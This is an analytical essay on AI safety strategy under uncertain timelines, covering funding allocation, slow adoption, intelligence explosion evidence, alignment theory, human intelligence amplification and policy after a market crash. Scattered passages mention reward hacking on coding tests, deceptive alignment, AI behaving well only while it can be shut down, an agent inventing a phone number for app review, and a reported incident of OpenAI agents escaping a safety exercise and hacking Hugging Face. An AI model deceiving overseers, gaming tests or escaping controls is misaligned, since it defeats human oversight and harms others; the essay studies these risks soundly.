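Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that a field can neglect slow work even if everyone in it has the right forecast. If every funder ranks projects by the same forecast and funds the top few, those projects get more money than they can use well and the slow ones get nothing. People stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders don't notice the gap because they see few good proposals.

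Suppose five funders each have one grant to spend on either testing current models or training new researchers. They all know that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2035 and 20% in 2045. The table gives the value of the first grant to each project.

| | 2028 (50%) | 2035 (30%) | 2045 (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing current models | 100 | 40 | 10 | 64 |
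| Training new researchers | 0 | 80 | 120 | 48 |

Each further grant to the same project is worth half as much as the one before. All five funders see that testing scores 64 and training scores 48, so they all choose testing. Their grants are worth 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4, or 124 in total. If three had funded testing and two had funded training, the total would have been 184 (64 + 32 + 16 + 48 + 24). The field would have been about 10% worse off if AI arrived in 2028, but more than twice as well off if it arrived in 2035 and ten times as well off if it arrived in 2045.

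A shorter forecast changes the best split but doesn't remove the problem. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2035 and 5% in 2045, the first testing grant is worth 86.5 and the first training grant 18. But the fifth testing grant is worth about 5, less than the first training grant, so one of the five funders should still pay for training.

The funders can fix this without changing their forecast. If they chose one after another and could see the earlier grants, the second funder would find that another testing grant was worth 32 and would pick training instead. A single large funder would also avoid the mistake if it compared the value of the next grant to each project, rather than the projects' average scores. The result depends on how quickly returns fall. If all five grants to testing kept their full value, everyone would be right to fund it. MacAskill and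 Taylor's doubts about spending tens of billions of dollars before 2027 suggest that returns to money would fall fast in the early case.

Benson-Tilsen's median forecast for AGI was about 2075, but his argument about funders doesn't depend on it. He also thinks alignment is too hard to solve in five years. Many people can't help if AGI comes that soon, so he would rather they did work that would be useful in twenty or fifty years than worried about AGI arriving in five.

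### Whether a small field can afford to hedge

Greenblatt accepts much of what Ord says about uncertainty but still thinks most people in the field should focus on an early arrival of transformative AI. Other experts' views do not change his forecast much. He also thinks that work for an early arrival carries over to a late one better than the reverse, so a field that concentrates on early dates would also be partly prepared for later ones. This argument is more convincing for research on current models than for plans that depend on one company or government. Another reply to Ord's essay disputes that the field is well prepared for an early arrival, because so few people work on buying more time.

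Another objection is that Ord should balance the whole world's effort, not just the AI safety field's. The world puts far too little effort into preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI, as Ord agrees. If a few thousand people work only on this, they may bring humanity's total effort closer to the right mix, even though their own field looks lopsided. But this works only if others do the slow work. Governments and universities will train plenty of AI engineers anyway. They are much less likely to look for alternatives to current alignment methods, because few of them think those methods might fail.

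The field's size matters most when projects need a minimum amount of money or staff. In the funding example, suppose that neither project achieves anything until it has three grants. If five funders split three to two, the two training grants would achieve nothing, so all five should fund testing. Six funders could support both projects, which would be better than putting all their grants into one. A field just below the size needed to support both projects should therefore concentrate on one date, even though a slightly larger field with the same forecast should not.

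Many slow projects can start small, however. Two people founded Giving What We Can, and a book needs only one author. Moving people into slow work also doesn't always leave a gap in urgent work. Ord wants people who can achieve something now to keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade to take that chance. Delaney notes that many people in the field are still junior and will have far more influence if AI comes later. A student with two years of study left loses little by preparing for 2035, but a senior researcher who leaves a leading laboratory to do the same may be very hard to replace before 2028.

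## The view that slow change is the normal case

Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill all plan around the date when developers will build a certain kind of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that this date matters much less, because people will take decades to put such AI to use. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the view seems to allow for something very like AGI within a few decades, and that "normal" is the wrong word for that.

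Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if capabilities rise fast, so a stall would not change their advice much. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in a guide to their paper "AI as Normal Technology" that people should not agree with them because of it, or disagree if a breakthrough came the next day.

### Why use lags behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the spread of those products through society. Narayanan illustrated this with software in his World Bank slides on *AI as Normal Technology*. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. Some people adopt the editor early to make simple apps, and society may later adapt to extremely personalised software.

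Different things limit how fast a technology is developed and how fast it is adopted. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games by playing against itself, needed only hours of practice. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Adoption can be slower still. Electric power did little for measured productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their plants around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

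Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years, so an enormous gain in ability would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also use the example of medicine, but they want people to work on speeding up trials rather than accept the delay.

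In 2026, AI's abilities were far ahead of its adoption. AI proved famous theorems and took on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, yet company surveys showed only modest effects on profit. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

This gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems to, because slow adoption could have a technical cause. Patel (2026) forecasts that transformative AI will arrive early, but he accepts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at work. If that is the main obstacle, one technical advance could remove much of it, whereas better models will help much less if companies have to reorganise as factories once did. Under either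 explanation, effects on profit would be modest in 2026.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor also corrected themselves about adoption, writing that they had been wrong to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. Early users had years to get used to the internet while prices fell and websites multiplied. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor still think that changing habits and organisations takes much longer.

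### The exception inside AI companies

AI developers face the shortest delays in adopting AI, because they invent the methods, build the tools and use them on their own work. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI's impact on real software engineering "appears to be modest", but that no longer holds for the leading laboratories. If AI also took over the research, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to hold back its capabilities.

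So far AI has taken over the engineering more than the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a group that includes Kapoor gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the two papers rejected both results. The agents were bad at judging what was worth publishing and at abandoning dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders had worked on the same questions themselves.

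Epoch AI got a similar result in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to match a recent training technique they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain. The test is hard because it compares the agents' work with an idea that had already worked for someone. OpenAI's own figures are just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

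All of this is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. If engineering takes 90% of a researcher's time and AI does all of it, her output rises tenfold, which is about the boost Cotra thinks the present pace requires. Her output cannot rise further until AI also helps choose the questions and judge the answers.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that even full automation would lead to runaway growth. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He estimates that this self-improvement loop would need to be 5–10 times stronger to sustain itself.

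Suppose each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement that is a fixed percentage of its size. At 100%, the loop sustains itself. Naam's estimate would correspond to 10–20%, and the further improvements together would add only 11–25% to progress. The AI Futures Project's interpretation of METR's findings, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone, would correspond to about 41%, which is much higher than Naam's figure but less than half of what a self-sustaining loop needs. However, the percentage may not stay fixed, and it would rise if AI took over more of the research.

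METR's estimate therefore weakens Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but not his claim that the loop is too weak to cause runaway growth. Naam says he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded instead that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Ord's position is between the two. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, he shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a fixed date unless the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. But growth can still be faster than exponential without this, so ruling out the most extreme explosion doesn't mean progress will be slow.

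Narayanan and Kapoor now take self-improvement more seriously than they did. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that their framework would hold even if it happened because many limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it did happen. By July 2026, Narayanan was defending the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. In November, Kapoor and colleagues announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, whose first research question is how to measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast society changes.

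### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare for harm through resilience, which means building many separate defences and the capacity to recover when one fails. They reject most limits on who may build or obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation), such as licence requirements and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

They argue that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that falling costs will let more do so, so governments would need ever harsher controls. Restrictions would also leave more applications relying on the same few models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every application that used it, as worms did with flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight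 First Amendment Institute, adds that nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no equivalent.

This is truer of copying the leading models than of building them, which takes enormous numbers of chips. But Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind, so restricting the leaders would mainly delay wider access. A plateau would shorten that delay, because the leading models would stop improving while others caught up.

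Their proposals are mostly ordinary policy:

| Aim | Policies |
|---|---|
| Strengthen society in general | Protect the free press and fair labour markets |
| Prepare institutions | Fund research on AI risks, require transparency from developers of high-stakes AI, bring technical experts into government, improve international cooperation |
| Notice and limit harm | Build early-warning systems, require reports of adverse events, protect whistleblowers and researchers |
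| Improve computer security | Use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids, and pay outside experts who find flaws |
| Prevent biological attacks | Screen synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials, ask trusted experts to test the safeguards |
| Spread control of AI | Encourage competition and open models, make AI widely available for defence, use several regulators |
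| Spread the benefits | Train workers, open up government data, clarify liability, strengthen safety nets |

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that spreading control could make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They recommend spreading control cautiously and being ready to change course. They hope that people with very different forecasts can agree on the other defences.

Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted the follow-up, agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but not about danger. By their account, he argues that AI can develop dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies stopping companies from selling some products. They reply that such controls have significant downsides and tend to expand, but they acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case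 on misuse therefore depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers. They expect a difficult transition and say that restricting access might help in the short run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of adoption gives a reason to worry here, because a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital has to find money and staff, then test and install each fix. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They call efforts such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but not enough on their own.

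Governments have also been slow to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the number of people who must cooperate. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to work together, and schools and hospitals have to act on what they are told. A president can restrict a few companies much more easily. As of May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety research.

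### Pressure from AI short of AGI

Institutions would need many of these defences even if AI never reached AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* describes AI as a powerful technology with civilian and military uses spreading through fallible institutions, and calculates risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. By that formula, a hospital that halves both its vulnerability and the damage from a successful attack cuts its risk by three-quarters, even if the threat stays the same. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should also be at the core of any national strategy for competing in AI.

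AI agents can already strain institutions that rely on work being expensive. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built an iPhone app and took it through Apple's review, making up a phone number for the review. Development cost $25, while checking the review's status cost $975. At that development cost, spammers could submit huge numbers of apps, and the paper recommends that app stores prepare for this. Narayanan and Kapoor see a related problem in law and science, where AI can help every competitor produce more without benefiting society.

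Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, thinks predictions of imminent AGI have harmed efforts to make AI safe. He also wants much more safety work, and writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that even 10–20 years is not a lot of time.

Some of his reasons for expecting a delay look much weaker now. In a draft from summer 2025, he saw no evidence that language models could outcompete human scientists and technologists, except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding", and he struggled to find any field in which they worked autonomously. The mathematics and day-long software tasks of 2026 are strong evidence against both claims. He also thought it absurd to expect all the weaknesses on his list to be solved within 24–36 months. That period runs until at least summer 2027, and the agents' poor results in open-ended research give his prediction some support.

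Marcus's point about time is stronger, because it depends on how fast institutions change. Narayanan and Kapoor note that society has had more than a century to develop standards for transport safety, and that people did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety in the early decades of the car. If a government took five years to pass an AI safety law and five more to train inspectors, the inspectors would start work after all of Marcus's shorter period and half of his longer one had passed.

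## The view that a stall is the time for new theory

Extra years could be used not only to build institutions but also to do basic research on how minds work and how people could control ones smarter than themselves. If today's methods level off, transformative AI will have to come from a different paradigm, and safety techniques designed for language models may not work on it. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy, an alignment researcher, says that policies that slow AI development only buy time, and asks, "buying us time for what?" She thinks theory is the best use of any delay.

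### AGI as a sequence of ideas

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as AI that affects the world as humanity does, by learning how to find things out and using the results to build powerful things. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that people will first build it by combining a set of deep ideas about intelligence, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (improving a system through many small corrections). He calls this the "conceptual AGI" view. He thinks more staff can barely speed up the process, because such ideas come from a few exceptional thinkers and many depend on earlier ideas.

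Suppose AGI needs six more ideas, and each takes a small group five years to find. If each idea depends on the one before, the work takes 30 years. Ten times as many people might cut each step to four years, but the total would still be 24 years. If the ideas are independent, six groups could find them all in five years.

This is also why he doubts that fast growth in computing power means AGI is close. That argument works only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks the number of original thinkers about intelligence is growing much more slowly than the supply of chips. In July 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, and a further 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 years after that. He admitted that he had almost no idea how much understanding was missing.

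Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disagrees with him in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski accepts that a model trained only to predict human text can't get much better than the text. But the laboratories have changed their methods twice. In 2022 they added training on human ratings, which moved the limit from what people can write to what people can judge. In 2024 they added training on problems with checkable answers, which need no human judge. Developers who fail to improve AI can try again, so they don't have to foresee every obstacle. AI that gains some of the missing abilities could also help find the rest.

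The evidence since then mostly favours Demski. In 2025, both Demski and Benson-Tilsen thought that models did badly on truly novel problems, and Demski found that the models' proofs of new theorems typically contained a hidden basic error. By late 2026, AI had proved famous theorems. Benson-Tilsen's case now depends more on the choice of questions, which agents still handled badly in the open-ended research test by Kapoor's group. AI could also weaken his claim about staff, because a system that thinks several times faster than a person could shorten each step in the sequence.

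A plateau would be evidence for Benson-Tilsen's view. If developers had added far more computing power, changed their methods several more times and still made little progress, missing ideas would be a much more likely explanation than they are today.

### Raising human intelligence

Benson-Tilsen doubts that people alive today can solve alignment in time, so he wants to raise human intelligence. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but someone trying to make a superintelligence safe may get only one attempt, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he argues that problems that must be solved on the first attempt depend especially on theory and foresight, so greater intelligence should help safety more than it helps reckless development.

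He compares the possible methods in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). He thinks simulating a human brain on a computer is too dangerous, because even a partial success could be a big step towards AGI. Linking brain areas with implants would probably take more than a million connections, and current electrodes kill more neurons than they record. He expects gene editing in adults to add two or three standard deviations of intelligence at best. He prefers reproductive genetics, in which parents would have a child from a cell with many gene variants linked to high IQ.

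His goal is to have many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. By his own arithmetic, existing genetic scores fall well short of this. They explain just over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about 0.35, which he rounds down to a third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would then add about 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or 50 points. For the same genome to add seven, the scores would have to explain about half the variation. The calculation also assumes that the relationship between score and IQ holds far beyond the range of any living person.

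The main technical obstacle is that nobody knows how to give such a cell the chemical marks on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs. The children would also need at least 20–25 years to become researchers, according to a reply to Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026). If clinics could start in 2035, the first children would begin work as researchers between 2055 and 2060, so a ten-year stall would be far too short. If Benson-Tilsen's 2023 probabilities are spread evenly within each period, they imply about a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2060. Ord's forecast implies a less than 50% chance that his milestone arrives after that year. Benson-Tilsen replies that even a successful pause needs a way out, and that finding one in 40 years instead of 50 might cut the risk of extinction by about a percentage point.

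Kosoy is pessimistic about the plan. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023), she argues that enhancing adults looks harder than solving alignment, and that genetic methods would take too long. She also fears that modifying brains nobody fully understands could change people's values in ways that are hard to detect.

Other objections are ethical. In replies to *New cause area*, critics argue that promoting anything close to eugenics damages health work in poorer countries and drives away members of groups that eugenicists persecuted. One also warns that advocates won't control how governments use the technology. Benson-Tilsen opposes coercion and wants the technology to be cheap and open to everyone, but acknowledges that there are real risks and open questions.

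The idea has attracted a little funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to grant $2 million to $4 million in 2026 to organisations working on human self-enhancement and empowerment, according to *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026).

### Theories meant to outlast language models

**Agent foundations** is the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is, meaning a system that has goals, learns about the world and makes plans. A theory this general would apply to language models, their successors and people.

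In *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, Benson-Tilsen explains why he thinks alignment needs such a theory. A highly capable mind keeps gaining knowledge, and some of it changes how the mind works. Strong goals then put pressure on every part of the mind, so most parts eventually change. A rule against killing people will last only if something in the mind actively preserves it, and nobody knows what could do that.

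The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did much of the early work. Its best-known result, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is logical induction, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. But MIRI never produced a design for a mind with stable goals. According to Kosoy, it later turned to policy because it believed there was too little time left to develop the theory, a reason that would no longer apply in a long stall.

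Some theorists did not count on a long wait. In *The Plan* (2021), John Wentworth proposed clearing up the basic confusions about agency and then building an AI that learns human values. His median estimate was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away, and he gave his plan a better than even chance of working in time.

**Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda** builds on the mathematics of machine learning, much of which assumes that the truth is among the possibilities a learner considers. Real agents can't meet this condition, because the world contains them and is far too complex for them to model in full. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism to deal with this problem, as Kosoy explained to Filan (2021).

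In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave some facts open, and the agent picks the plan with the highest guaranteed expected value. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%. Going out without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so the expected value could be as low as 4. Taking an umbrella is worth 5 either way, so the agent takes one.

In 2025, Appel and Kosoy published limits on how much worse such an agent can do than the best available policy. *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* explains that the algorithm behind the result forms its beliefs much as logical induction does, which connects two separate lines of theory. Kosoy ultimately wants to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions, but in 2023 she wrote that the theory still had a long way to go.

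This research is cheap. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reported that her two-person group had spent about $400,000 in a year. At that rate, a decade of the group's work would cost about $4 million. Her request for money to hire a third researcher raised nothing, which fits Benson-Tilsen's complaint that funders with the same forecast neglect slow work.

**Steven Byrnes** is preparing for a more specific kind of system, brain-like AGI. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller, mostly innate part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part supplies basic drives, such as hunger and the wish for company. Byrnes expects engineers to reproduce the learning part eventually, and they would then have to choose its drives. He is therefore trying to work out how the innate part produces compassion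 and other social instincts. He has published a long introduction to the problem and detailed hypotheses about the brain circuits involved, but he doesn't yet have a set of drives he would trust in an AGI.

### Candidates for the next paradigm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In 2022 he proposed systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data, then use that knowledge to plan. Their designers would set goals and limits, and the systems would search for actions that achieve the goals within those limits. He later left Meta to start a company that develops such systems.

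David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want AI to learn mainly from its own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data will soon limit progress. Their agents would learn over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as exam results or a user's heart rate, and might reason in ways people don't. Byrnes replied that such rewards would not make an agent care about people, so it would deceive them whenever that raised its reward.

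These proposals differ from today's systems in two ways that matter for safety: LeCun's systems would have explicit goals, and Silver and Sutton's agents would depend much less on human examples. Developers could also combine either approach with a language model, and more of today's safety work would then remain useful.

### What present safety work would carry over

Kosoy warns that a large change in AI design could make earlier alignment techniques irrelevant, leaving developers with very capable AI before anyone knew how to align it. How much earlier work they would lose depends on what each technique relies on.

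| What the method depends on | Examples | If the next AI learns mainly from video or its own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human text | Training a model to follow written principles | Works only once the system understands language, which may be too late to shape its goals |
| Readable reasoning | Checking a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | Fails if the system doesn't reason in words |
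| The structure of one kind of network | Mapping the features and circuits inside a transformer | Some mathematical tools may work on other neural networks, but researchers would have to make new maps |
| Nothing specific to a design | Restricting access, monitoring actions, testing for dangerous abilities, preventing theft | Mostly carries over, although the tests need rewriting |

Language models could also help make their successors safe. After a plateau, developers would have years to study the existing models before relying on them as trusted monitors for a new kind of AI.

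The arrival of language models was a change of this kind. Around 2016, safety researchers mostly thought about agents that pursued a reward or goal their designers had specified. Several of their ideas are still in use. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two clips looked better. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers now use the term for language models that cheat on coding tests. They also test models for deceptive alignment, an idea from 2019 about an AI that behaves well in training in order to protect other goals.

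Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, never became a standard way to train language models. Neither did penalties for side effects or agents that choose randomly among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. MIRI's mathematics has had little visible effect on how laboratories train or test their models.

Descriptions of problems therefore lasted better than solutions. The most successful solution required only that a person could compare two results, so it assumed very little about the AI. But this history may be too encouraging, because the agents of 2017 and the language models of 2026 are both neural networks trained partly by reinforcement learning. A more radical change in AI might leave less of the earlier work in use. It could also revive ideas that researchers had dropped, such as penalties for side effects, which would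 fit naturally into LeCun's systems because those systems plan towards an explicit goal.

A new paradigm might be more dangerous even if much of this work carried over. Forethought suggests that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe" because it starts from human text. It says that an AI trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to teach human goals. Silver and Sutton's agents would resemble that AI more than today's models do.

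Kosoy agrees that human data helps but doubts that it helps enough. She thinks people will need AI powerful enough to defend them against dangerous AI, and such a system would have to make plans far beyond anything in its human examples. Nobody knows whether it would keep the values it learned from those examples when making such plans.

### Whether theory drifts without systems to test it on

Theorists can spend years proving things about agents that nobody will ever build. Other mathematicians can check the proofs, but not whether the definitions fit an AI that doesn't exist yet. By contrast, the researchers who taught a robot to do a backflip could see at once whether their method worked. MIRI's experience supports this objection, since its years of theory contributed little to the safety methods that laboratories use.

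Kosoy replies that experiments can mislead too. An AI might behave well only because people can still shut it down, so every test would go well until it became powerful enough to resist. Tools for looking inside the AI might reveal this, but researchers would need a theory, or some other reliable measure, to know whether the tools worked. She still wants experiments. Her plan is to develop a theory, test it in ways that would do little harm if it were wrong, and go back to the theory if a test fails.

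Some theory can already be tested on existing systems. Nobody fully understands why neural networks learn as well as they do, and Kosoy's group hopes to explain part of it. The UK's AI Security Institute also lists learning theory among its research areas, and its *Learning Theory* notes that a model can do well in training and still act unsafely in a different setting. A theory that predicted when this happens would be useful now, and researchers could soon find out if it was wrong.

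Her reply is weaker for claims about how a superintelligent mind would change itself, because no one can test them properly on current systems. A plateau would help a little. MIRI's early theorists had no generally capable AI to study, whereas theorists in a plateau would have capable models that changed slowly enough for careful experiments. AI could also do much of the mathematics, but people would still have to choose the definitions, and a theory that starts from the wrong ones can drift from reality even if its proofs are good.

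## The view that a stall should be used, or made, to win lasting limits

Kosoy and Benson-Tilsen would use a delay for research, but others would use it for politics, because a law can stay in force after a new method or new money ends the delay. Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, wants campaigners to be ready to win restrictions after a crash in AI shares. The AI Futures Project wants governments to cause the delay themselves.

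### A crash as an opening

In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, Ellen (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing more than $5 billion a year and could lose users to cheaper models. If investors gave up on them, the companies would have less money, their executives would be distracted, and journalists and the public would turn on them for the waste. Ellen thinks campaigners could then win restrictions that the companies would normally block.

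He expects AI safety groups to be badly placed for this. Many of them advise companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful, and after a crash people would ridicule that assumption. He therefore favours laws that people can support without believing in AGI, such as limits on computing power, curbs on data scraping, protection for workers and product liability. Artists, environmentalists and privacy campaigners already have reasons to want such laws. But coalitions take years to build, so he wants funders to pay experienced organisers outside AI safety to start building them before a crash.

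Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, predicts the opposite. He thinks a crash would reduce urgency, make policy harder to pass for several years, and make people who had warned about AI look like alarmists. Ellen and Todd agree that warnings about powerful AI would lose credibility, as they did with some US officials after GPT-5 disappointed in August 2025. They disagree about whether other complaints against AI companies would be enough to pass a law without those warnings.

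### What Congress did after earlier crashes

The Nasdaq share index peaked in March 2000 and lost about two-thirds of its value over the next two years, but this alone didn't lead to a major law. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, and the House of Representatives passed a bill the following April. The Senate's stronger version faced opposition until late June 2002, when the telecoms company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion in costs. The Senate passed it 97–0 within three weeks, and it became the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to oversee auditors.

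An online privacy bill did worse in the same Congress. A Senate committee approved it in May 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill addressed a real complaint about internet companies, but poor privacy had not caused investors' losses.

Congress took longer to pass the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which came 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. By then, the government had rescued other banks with public money, unemployment was close to 10%, and Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. The act imposed stricter supervision on large banks and created a consumer protection bureau.

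Both laws lasted, but Congress later weakened them. It exempted smaller and newer companies from parts of Sarbanes–Oxley in 2010 and 2012. In 2018 it raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face Dodd–Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023.

This history partly supports Ellen. Crashes can produce lasting laws, and Congress can act within weeks if a bill is ready. But Congress responded to fraud and bailouts rather than to falling share prices, and it mostly regulated whatever had caused the losses. If an AI crash came from borrowing too much to build data centres, the natural response would be rules on debt and disclosure, which would do little to limit dangerous AI.

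### AI bills in autumn 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most ambitious AI bill of 2026, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September, before the worst of the autumn's share falls. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and by early December it had not become law.

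A milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency publish standards for deploying AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that companies could ignore the standards.

The fall in share prices did not visibly help or hurt the ban. According to *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, and Sanders called for a pause again in early December. Their sense of urgency came largely from other sources. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

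Ellen had argued against relying on such a warning shot because nobody can predict when one will come, AI might already be too capable by then, and companies could still raise money by promising safer models. But so far, a warning shot has helped proposed restrictions more than falling shares have. Todd's prediction remains largely untested, because AI was still improving quickly while shares fell. His argument applies best to a crash that makes AI look less powerful.

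### Data centres outlast their investors

A reply to Ellen's post raises a practical problem. AI companies can cut spending on training quickly, but data centres take years of use to pay for themselves. After a crash, data centre owners would keep running them as long as customers paid more than the cost of electricity and operations. Computing would become cheaper, and cloud companies would bear much of the loss. If computing made up 60% of an AI company's costs and its price halved, the company's total costs would fall by 30%.

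Ellen called this "a solid point" that he had forgotten to consider. He added that cheap chips might last at least three years, and that researchers who had given up on scaling could use them to try new designs. A crash could therefore speed up the search for the next paradigm. He answers that a crash is not enough without an organised movement to exploit it. But that movement would also need to win limits on how companies use existing data centres, since stopping new ones would leave the cheap chips in use.

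### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the group thinks governments should slow AI down without relying on a crash. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Other countries with major AI projects or parts of the chip supply chain join later, and each country regulates its own companies.

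**The checks** should work even if both governments try to cheat. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains them in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies make AI chips, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory to licensed data centres. They can find most existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The group estimates that these methods would account for 98.5% of chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

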